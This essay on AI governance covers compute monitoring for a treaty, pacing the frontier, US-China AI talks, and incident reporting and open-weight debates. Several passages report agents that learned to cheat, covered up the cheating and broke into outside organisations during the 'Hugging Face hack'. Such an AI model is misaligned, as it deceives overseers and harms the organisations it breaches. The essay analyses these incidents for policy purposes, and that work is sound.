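An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The table assumes that training uses 40% of that capacity and that each chip, together with its cooling and other equipment, draws about 1.5 kilowatts.

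| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 0.15 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1.5 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 15 megawatts |

These figures are a problem for a treaty that relies on finding secret data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, cites 10,000 H100 equivalents as a size at which detection is possible. That figure comes from a single analysis, which does not establish the smallest site investigators could find. If they could not find sites smaller than 10,000 H100 equivalents, a country could break the limit in a month with 1,000 hidden chips, using no more electricity than some factories. Inspectors would therefore have to track chips from manufacture onwards as well as search for suspicious buildings.

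*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews ways to monitor AI computing. Electricity meters give a rough measure of computing, and infrared cameras can detect heat from an undeclared site. Software can distinguish AI training from other work, but researchers have tested it in cloud data centres whose operators cooperate and have not systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. The software is less accurate when a developer splits training among several providers. Reinforcement learning is also harder to identify because the model spends much of its training time attempting tasks, which can look much like ordinary use.

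Inspectors at a declared site know where the chips are but must find out what the chips are doing without copying trade or military secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data traffic into and out of the computing cluster. The inspectors' equipment turns the traffic into timestamped hashes, short codes that change if the data changes. The inspectors can later pick a day and require the operator to show that the work it declared, such as answering customers' questions, matches that day's codes. This provides evidence of what the chips did, but someone still has to judge whether the work was allowed.

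Several gaps remain even if all these tools work. *How to Catch a GPU* does not cover how the US and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, or what should happen if one caught the other cheating. It also leaves aside legal and commercial objections, which could block inspections before any technical limit matters. Active concealment has had little study.

A fixed ceiling would also weaken over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, which is below the ceiling. MIRI's draft treaty restricts some research into algorithms for this reason, but power meters and infrared cameras can't detect that research. Enforcement would mean monitoring researchers, which is much more intrusive than monitoring data centres and likely to reduce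 support for the treaty in democracies.

### Pacing the frontier

Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Employees of AI companies called for it in a July 2026 letter. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that the whole industry slow down.

Amodei's two reasons were that AI had begun to accelerate its own development since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face hack had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's fear and he gives no calculation for it, but he is well placed to know what the next models can do.

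Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when people first called for one, because models then were too simple to reveal much about deception or loss of control. Researchers can now study those problems directly, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The argument for slowing development depends on how long the safety work takes. Suppose models will reach a dangerous level in 12 months and the work needed to handle them will take 18. If developers cut the rate of progress by a third, models will reach that level in 18 months, when the work is done. If the work takes 20 years, the same cut is almost useless.

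Amodei proposed a three-step plan for pacing AI development, which he explicitly distinguished from halting it. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check its training as well as its finished models. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI soon followed.

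#### Objections from people who want a halt

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Sanders comparing pacing to easing off the accelerator on the way to a cliff. The article also reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think regulators cannot safely approve models one at a time, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might do later. Official approval could then make a dangerous model look safe.

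In November, Amodei (2026) answered in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a halt is both infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the first of these reasons applies only to a pause that leaves China out. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that bound everyone, because the answer affects what work is needed. If Amodei would support one, the obstacle is verification, and governments could pay researchers to improve it. If he would still refuse, the disagreement is about whether companies can make advanced AI safe, and Mowshowitz finds nothing in Amodei's essay that explains why he thinks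 they can.

#### Objections from people who see self-interest

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that every step would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public. His main objection is to the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because governments force them to. Karpf also expects pay to undermine the evaluators' independence, because they will eventually apply for jobs at the company if they earn a fifth of what its employees do, and will depend on the company if it pays them as much as its employees.

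The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a related complaint from the right, that Anthropic could easily afford heavy rules that could put a start-up out of business. The article adds that METR, an evaluator Amodei favours, is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, the company's president. It also says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and a family connection does not show that its findings are wrong. The Accenture contract is harder to defend, because an evaluator with that much to lose has an obvious reason to avoid offending its client.

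The cartel charge has some basis in economics, because competitors who agree to release better products more slowly are restricting supply, whatever their motives. Ramos asks in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* whether American antitrust law would allow such an agreement. Amodei had already acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. A limit set by law would avoid most of this problem.

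By the end of November, Amodei was asking for such a law. Under his proposal, regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The rules would cover only frontier companies, which partly answers the complaint about start-ups, though a small company would face them once it caught up.

Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of its intentions than its chief executive's essays are. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy group, complained that the company's lobbyists had promoted only one bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when it threatened imminent catastrophe. If Anthropic now uses its money and influence to support a stronger bill, the charge of self-interest will look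 much weaker.

The first step has already proved hard. Mowshowitz says that AI companies have let evaluators in but not shown them everything an employee can see, partly to protect their intellectual property. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic are consistent with this.

### What the US and China have agreed

Amodei's third step drew criticism in China, where the state-run *Global Times* called his plan an attempt to preserve American dominance, as Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump also rejected a slowdown. Later in September, however, the American and Chinese governments agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their statements side by side. The main difference is that the American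 statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement uses "AI". Both governments scheduled the next exchange for November.

On 11 November the United States and China were still setting up the channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the news agency Report in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). He also said the two countries intended to share good practice on testing new models before deployment and to keep AI development under human control.

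Trump and Xi Jinping met in China later that month. Bessent said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put this in writing. The two militaries therefore have no agreed definition of which decisions the agreement covers, and a commander who approves a list of 200 targets in a minute might count as taking part.

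The incident channel could still prevent a war. If agents from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American power company during a test, the Chinese government could quickly say that it had not ordered an attack and explain how to stop the agents. But each government would be reporting on itself, so neither could use the channel to confirm that the other was telling the truth or to detect a secret training run. The channel is much closer to the incident reporting in the American state laws than to MIRI's treaty.

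Moving from one to the other would require inspections, which neither government has offered. In November Trump repeated that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The US also restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and Amodei wants to keep those restrictions. The restrictions probably help American companies stay ahead, which makes it safer for those companies to slow down. But they also give China a reason to make its own chips, and Barnett and Scher warn that domestic production would remove the supply chain that could be monitored under an agreement.

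The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that Amodei's second step is too narrow for the dangers he describes. It proposes a United Nations process on verification, led mainly by the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. Those countries have a strong claim to a say, since a botnet would spread beyond the country that built it. A UN process would add legitimacy, but the UN would still face the main obstacle, which is persuading the US and China to admit inspectors.

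### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the premise that these plans share. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society, but over decades and under human control. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

They begin by separating three stages, each with its own limits on how fast it can move. Researchers develop new methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations adopt the products. A method has little economic effect until it passes through the other two stages. A model might be trained to read medical scans in a month, but a hospital would still have to test it, insure it, retrain its doctors and decide who is responsible for a missed tumour. That delay would give the hospital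 time to find mistakes while only a few patients were exposed to them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that once AI is much better than it is now, a growing share of human work will consist of controlling it. By control, they mean that people and organisations will keep the authority and AI will remain a tool. They think this requires no technical breakthrough or drastic laws.

Because they are uncertain about how AI will develop, they present their account as the median outcome, without giving probabilities, and want governments to make reducing uncertainty a priority. For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover. For example, a water company could keep backups offline and train staff to run its pumps by hand. This would limit the damage from an AI-aided attack whichever model the attackers used. The same measures would also help against ordinary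 hackers and floods, so unlike a halt, they would be useful even if the danger from AI turned out to be imaginary.

Restrictions could also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic attempts to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. Its main dangers would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. A licence that only three companies can obtain gives them more power over prices, information and governments. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers this concentration of power a greater danger than an AI takeover. TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, quotes him as saying that centralised control of AI is the most important issue because AI will shape all the information people receive.

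Barnett and Scher's strongest reply is about harm that nobody can recover from. Offline backups can restore a water company's systems, but they are no use against an engineered virus that spreads faster than doctors can respond. Resilience reduces the harm from each failure, so it works best when people will have a chance to learn from the first one.

#### What the 2026 incidents imply

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay fifteen months before the Hugging Face hack. The two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who hold a similar view, argue that the hack has an ordinary explanation: training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents learned to cheat and cover it up, and the test conditions made this worse. Human hackers had used many of the agents' methods for decades. The writers accept that AI could contribute to a catastrophe, but think fear of extinction distracts from the ways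 people might misuse AI.

The causes of the incidents fit this account well. Better network controls and monitoring could have prevented much of what went wrong, and a human maintainer stopped the most serious attempt at AISI. But two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins. This shows how little resilience there is now, which is a reason to build more.

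The incidents are harder to reconcile with the argument from slow adoption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were inside OpenAI, where a new model can start work without waiting for customers, insurers or regulators. If METR is right that AI has helped Anthropic progress about twice as fast as before, AI developers are also adopting AI very quickly in the research that produces their next models. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about how quickly AI changes the wider economy.

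Together, the incidents support their recommendation of resilience but weaken their case against stronger rules for frontier developers' internal work. The incidents do not show that superintelligence is possible or that people could not control it.

### How alignment difficulty and time affect the choice

A simple comparison shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *p* be the probability that continuing as now ends in catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, *C* the loss from an unnecessary halt, and *h* the chance that an attempted halt works. The comparison leaves out the loss from a halt that prevents a catastrophe, on the assumption that it is small next to *L*.

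Expected loss from continuing: *pL*

Expected loss from trying to halt: (1 − *p*)*C* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L*

Trying to halt is better when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *hL*)

If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as a needless halt, a halt that is certain to work is worth trying when *p*, the probability of catastrophe without a halt, exceeds 10%. If the halt has only a one in five chance of working, *p* has to exceed 36%. Better verification can make a halt more likely to work, so it can change the decision even if estimates of *p* stay the same.

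MIRI takes *L* to be human extinction, so the required *p* is tiny even if the halt is unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor think *p* is low and *C* is high. Their position is stronger because a badly designed halt could also leave one government in control of AI for generations. A loss that lasting might be comparable with the catastrophe the halt was supposed to prevent.

Most of these quantities depend largely on two unknowns, how hard alignment is and how soon advanced AI arrives. Harder alignment raises *p* and means a halt has to last longer. If advanced AI arrives sooner, countries have less time to make a halt work, which lowers *h*.

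| | Advanced AI within a few years | Advanced AI decades away |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment needs a few more years of work** | Pacing could give researchers enough time | Resilience and ordinary regulation could adapt as AI improves |
| **Alignment needs decades of work** | Only a halt would give researchers enough time, and countries are unprepared for one | Countries could build and test the means to halt before they needed them |

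A US national AI project makes most sense to people who think alignment is fairly easy and China is close behind. If alignment is hard, a country that wins the race to build advanced AI mainly becomes the first to lose control of it.

Nobody knows which cell describes the world. The bottom-left one is the most troubling because a halt is most necessary and least ready there. Barnett and Scher think that even if world leaders agreed tomorrow to build an Off Switch, building it would probably take months or more. Chip registers and traffic recorders would have to exist before the decision to halt, so governments that want the option of halting have to pay for them while they still disagree about the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor might accept some of this equipment as a way to reduce uncertainty, since governments could use a chip register to see how much computing there is without giving anyone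 the power to switch it off.

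## Whether concern for one horizon takes attention from the other

A government that pays for a chip register has less money to investigate biased hiring software. Some critics claim more broadly that any talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI is already doing. Others complain that people who concentrate on present harms neglect the risk of catastrophe. Both groups assume that more concern for one kind of risk means less for the other.

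Whether concern about short-term AI risks takes attention from long-term ones, or the reverse, depends on which resource is scarce. A voter can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, so public concern can grow for both. A researcher who spends a year on one problem cannot spend that year on the other, although a new funder could pay for a second researcher. Legislative time is the hardest to expand because a session has a fixed number of days.

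### The claim in both directions

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the usual complaint into a formal argument. Its main premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment
- technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks
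- politicians aim their bills at AI that does not exist yet

According to the argument, these effects distract people from present harms if they occur. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. For example, funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of extinction does.

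They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction could occur. They offer limited evidence that attention to present harms has persisted, mainly examples of legislation and a 2023 analysis of Google searches and funding for AI ethics organisations, and they call the empirical evidence "suggestive". One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

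In 2023, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The philosopher Huw Price argued against this in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), relying on a basic rule of risk management: the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. If prevention costs the same, a loss a thousand times larger has to be a thousand times less likely.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. For AI that might threaten the whole human species, Price suggests commercial aviation's accident rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Aviation has about three serious accidents a year and roughly 100,000 flights a day, which is around one accident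 per 10 million flights.

One objection is that such a rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His rule is a good answer to *Nature*'s advice to stop discussing the subject, but it doesn't determine how many researchers or days of debate the subject should get. Price wants people to work on both present harms and the risk of an AI disaster, and he does not show that work on present harms caused the neglect of that risk.

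Work on present harms may also reduce the risk of catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms AI does now can make other existential risks worse. If AI-generated falsehoods led people to distrust health officials, for example, an engineered pandemic would be harder to stop. The paper proposes this mechanism but does not estimate how large its effect is, so the argument cannot justify relying only on work against disinformation to prevent catastrophe.

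### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments with 10,800 people to test how such narratives affect public concern. Two were in the United States, and the third was split equally between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style similar across groups.

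The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they even raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found no such reduction.

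These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people less concerned about other risks. But participants rated each kind of risk separately, so they could give both the highest score. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

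Making people choose between risks comes closer to a real trade-off. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts each picked the three risks out of 24 that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had spread their choices evenly, 12.5% would have picked each risk. They most often picked weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). The experts therefore had no single overriding concern, but one round of choices cannot show whether attention to one risk had reduced attention to another.

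### Research effort

Studies of the divide among researchers usually compare AI ethics, which concentrates on fairness, accountability and present harms, with AI safety, which concentrates on robustness, control and catastrophic risk. This division only roughly matches the one between short-term and long-term concerns, because much safety research is about today's systems.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write papers together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83% of collaborations were within one field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. Yet 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so the boundary is less sharp than the collaboration figure suggests.

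Roytburg and Miller classed 2,959 papers as purely ethics and 2,874 as purely safety, so neither field had displaced the other at these conferences. The two fields could still have very different budgets.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how researchers in AI ethics and AI safety treat each other's field. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 from an existing collection of safety research and the websites of 35 safety laboratories and researchers. They left out 19 papers whose full text they could not obtain. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 for engagement (how directly it addresses the other field) and for integration (how far it combines the concerns of both). Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high.

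| Category | Engagement | Integration | What the researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disengagement** | Low | Low | Keep to their own field | 3,373 |
| **Compartmentalised coexistence** | Low | High | Include both sets of concerns without discussing the tension between them | 72 |
| **Critical bridging** | High | High | Discuss the disagreement and look for joint work | 59 |
| **Radical confrontation** | High | Low | Reject the other field's approach | 32 |

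An author can fall into the "disengagement" category simply by having no reason to mention the other field. Someone who tests a skin-cancer detector on darker skin, for example, does not need to discuss human extinction. Open hostility appears in under 1% of papers, although it is more than four times as common among ethics papers as among safety papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores for 272 papers by hand. Their initial agreement with the model was only moderate, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations for the disputed scores and changed their own scores where the explanations persuaded them. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures are not an independent check. The finding that most researchers keep to their own field would probably hold even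 with many scoring errors, but the division of the remaining 163 papers might not.

The study tests whether researchers ignore each other, not whether they take each other's resources. Two laboratories on separate grants can ignore each other without either losing money. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the influence of funding an open question.

*AI Safety for Everyone*, an earlier review by the same pair (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), is more relevant to how researchers spend their effort. The pair selected 383 papers on AI safety from about 2,800 search results and sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails on a corrupted image. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers that dealt directly with existential risk. Existential risk therefore did not dominate published safety research up to November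 2023, when the search ended.

The method favours this result to some extent. One of the search terms was "robust", which brings in work on noisy data, and the review left out most preprints and the online forums where people often discuss catastrophic risk. The review also describes what safety researchers study, not what they would have studied if nobody had worried about extinction. Grant records would be a better test. If foundations cut their grants for work on present harms when they began to fund work on catastrophe, that would be crowding-out, whereas money from new donors would have increased total funding.

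### Legislative time

None of these studies measures legislative time, where a trade-off is most likely. Swoboda and colleagues cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Later decisions have not followed that pattern. Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, in 2025, and in 2026 the EU delayed its rules for hiring software but not those for general-purpose models.

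Critics could reasonably cite both events as examples of the displacement they predicted. But legislators may have had other reasons, such as pressure from employers, and nobody has shown that rules on present harms would have fared better if the risk of extinction had never been raised. The pattern also differs between places. Iluobe and Selvan found that African governments talk mostly about present harms.

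A proper test of the distraction claim would compare committee hours, staff and bills before and after a sudden rise in concern about extinction. It could use May 2023, when leading AI scientists and executives signed a joint statement on the risk. Until someone runs this test, the claim is weakest for public concern and unsettled for research money and legislative time.

### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reason

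Campaigners can lose influence by fighting over attention even if there is enough for both causes. Stix and Maas (2021) warn in *Bridging the Gap* that policymakers may come to see a divided community as a collection of interest groups. They recommend an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement on what to do between people who disagree about why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example. Such agreements suit cases where the underlying disagreement is hard to resolve and a shared practical problem is urgent.

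Stix and Maas support the proposal with cases from other technologies. In 1975, biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California and set common standards for research on recombinant DNA. American scientists who jointly opposed anti-missile defences helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled publicly in the early 2000s and may have lost influence as a result. These cases suggest that cooperation is worthwhile, but there are only three. The opponents of anti-missile defences also had one concrete goal, which people worried about AI lack.

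Stix and Maas, summarizing their proposal in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), add that the real disagreements do not divide neatly into a near-term and a long-term camp. People who work together on one measure may therefore oppose each other on another.

Ordinary risk management is another way to deal with both kinds of risk. Managers in a hospital or a factory place each risk on a grid by its likelihood and severity, then decide whether to accept it, reduce it, pass it on (through insurance, for example) or stop the activity that causes it. Biased hiring would go among the likely risks and extinction among the most severe. Both would need a response, and dealing with one would not remove the need to deal with the other.

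The grid is hard to fill in. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Many critics reject figures like this as speculation, and some object to the grid itself, because deciding which risks to score is partly a political choice. The method at least makes people state their assumptions, since anyone who wants to ignore extinction, or to spend half the budget on it, has to write down a probability.

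In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) go further and argue that the two kinds of concern strengthen each other. They think both justify oversight at every stage, from design and training to release and later fine-tuning. Their example is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The same exercise can reveal whether the model produces abusive text, how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains.

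Tokson and colleagues also expect a political benefit. Laws against today's harms would give legislators something to amend when more capable systems arrive, and fear of catastrophe could win support for those laws from people who would not otherwise care about privacy or discrimination. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it. Red teams also have limited time, and a team with two weeks has to decide how many days to spend on abusive text and how many on biological weapons.

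One safeguard can also undermine another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) cite evidence that some methods for reducing toxic language make models less fair to marginalised groups. People who agree that a developer should regulate a model's output can therefore still disagree about how to do so.

### A measure both camps can support

Incident reporting is a good candidate for this kind of agreement. People concerned about present harms want a record of wrongful decisions so that victims can seek redress and regulators can spot patterns. Those worried about catastrophe want to learn of near misses before a similar failure does irreversible damage. Both groups can support a law that requires companies to report serious failures without agreeing on which failures matter most.

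Researchers have made little use of this common ground. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of the 38 safety papers in the bridging category, but only one of the 21 ethics papers, addressed public oversight, which includes auditing and incident reporting.

The agreement becomes harder to keep once someone drafts the law. The table gives the answers each side would probably prefer.

| Question for the drafter | To address present harms | To prevent catastrophe |
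|---|---|---|
| **What is an incident?** | A hiring tool wrongly rejects a group of applicants | An agent escapes its test environment, even if it hurts nobody |
| **Who can read the report?** | The public, including the people affected | Officials first, because the details could help an attacker |
| **What happens afterwards?** | The company compensates people and corrects the product | The company stops similar work until it finds the cause |

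The first question matters because the American state laws define an incident so narrowly that they exclude the hiring tool and may also exclude the escape. Each camp could therefore support incident reporting and end up with a law that doesn't cover the incident it cares about.

### A measure that divides them

Restricting open-weight models is much harder to agree on. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. For people who fear catastrophe, publishing the weights has the same drawback as theft, because nobody can recall the copies. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they would want its weights kept private.

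Many people concerned about present harms worry more about who controls AI and who can afford it. Outside researchers can examine an open model for bias without asking the company's permission. A hospital that runs its own copy of an open model can keep using it after the developer raises its prices. Kapoor and colleagues, whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote, think open models are probably essential to protect against companies changing their strategy.

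Some people who fear catastrophe also fear a monopoly on powerful AI, so the division is not entirely neat. Still, of the 15 themes in the 163 papers, only openness differed significantly in frequency between the three categories of engagement.

The case for joint regulation does not remove this conflict. Tokson and colleagues suggest that laws against immediate harms might deter open-source development, which they consider an advantage because such development is hard to regulate. Someone who values open models as a check on large companies would see that effect as a reason to oppose such laws.

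For some models, a developer can compromise by releasing the model in stages or by giving selected researchers access without publishing the weights. But a hospital cannot rely on a model that only selected researchers can use. If a model is sufficiently dangerous, somebody eventually has to decide whether to publish the weights, and the two sets of reasons support opposite decisions.

### When a shared measure hides a disagreement

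When two groups agree on a measure for different reasons, their agreement lasts as long as those reasons lead to the same action. It often breaks down during implementation, when officials have to define a vague word or divide a budget.

Suppose, for example, that both camps supported the creation of a reporting office with ten analysts, who each work 1,600 hours a year, or 16,000 hours in total. In its first year the office receives 3,000 reports of unfair decisions, which take four hours each, and 20 reports of agents escaping control, which take 400 hours each. The first group needs 12,000 hours and the second needs 8,000, so the office is 4,000 hours short. It must either leave 1,000 reports of unfair decisions unexamined or drop ten investigations of escaped agents, and the two camps will want different cuts.

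More capable AI could also end an agreement. Suppose officials begin to see signs in the office's records that developers are losing control of their newest systems. People who fear catastrophe would want officials to use those records to halt training. Some of their partners in the agreement might oppose a halt because it would protect the companies that already have powerful models.

Drafters can prevent some of these disputes by writing two definitions of an incident, reserving staff for each and keeping dangerous technical details in a confidential annex. That makes the law harder to pass, because it raises the argument that vague wording avoids. Passing an imperfect incident-reporting law first is probably worth it, since legislators can amend a definition later but nobody can fully reconstruct records that companies never kept. Vague wording is much riskier in a law on open models,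 because a developer could publish a dangerous model's weights before anyone had settled what the law meant.

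## Building government capacity now or committing to rules now

Passing an imperfect law and amending it later works only if legislators get the chance to amend it. In the United States, that may take a long time. Congress passed just 27 bills that became law in 2023 (Winter and Bullock, *Radical Optionality*, 2026), so an early rule can stay in force after the knowledge it was based on is out of date.

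Some early decisions widen the choices available later, while others narrow them. If a government hires thirty people who can test frontier models, a future minister can use their skills whether a new law is strict, mild or never passed. By contrast, California's SB 1047, the catastrophic-risk bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1, its leading reasoning system. Had SB 1047 become law, legislators would have needed a new bill to change the $100 million figure.

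Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. It depends on learning something useful in the meantime and still having time to act on it.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, who work at the policy group LawAI, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while they build the ability to regulate well later. They call this strategy radical optionality, and they base it on four assumptions:

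- transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, has a real chance of arriving within ten years
- nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to handle them
- a technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight
- governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists

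The argument depends mostly on the last assumption. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and give an agency legal powers, and it cannot do these things in a week. An agency that starts recruiting on the day a dangerous model appears will still be hiring when it needs to respond.

Most of the proposed measures collect information. Developers would publish what they can safely reveal and send more sensitive details to a federal agency, since state governments generally lack secure ways to handle them. Auditors would check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. The law would also protect employees who report a serious danger, even if their employer has done nothing illegal. Winter and Bullock's example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. They think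 a company could probably have legally released a similar model without warning.

Other measures build the ability to use that information. Congress would give a permanent legal basis and more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models. Its British counterpart, AISI, receives roughly ten times as much funding. A "reserve corps" of private-sector experts could advise the government in an emergency. Agencies rather than legislatures would define "frontier model" so that the definition could change quickly. The government would also set voluntary security standards for developers, because it can't control the use of a model that a foreign power has stolen.

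Winter and Bullock expect all this to place very little burden on companies. They calculate that an abandoned reporting rule from the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The estimate excludes the testing needed for those emails, but the companies already did much of it.

The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify the cost. The argument is weaker for hiring experts than for spending money, because few people can test a frontier model, and each one who joins a government leaves an outside evaluator or a developer's safety team.

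#### The case against inaction and precaution

Winter and Bullock argue against leaving AI to the market, saying that nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important in war, governments will step in whether or not they are ready, and an unprepared government is likely to regulate badly. Companies therefore have their own reason to want competent regulators.

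Winter and Bullock also reject the strictest form of precaution, under which a developer would have to prove a system safe before building it. They argue that such a rule could do more harm than the risk it addresses, because research would continue in authoritarian states and advanced AI might prevent a war or a pandemic. They also doubt that governments can predict which rules they will need. For example, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, but the personal computer soon made the law mostly obsolete. One failed law is weak evidence, and they acknowledge successes such as the agreement that protected the ozone layer.

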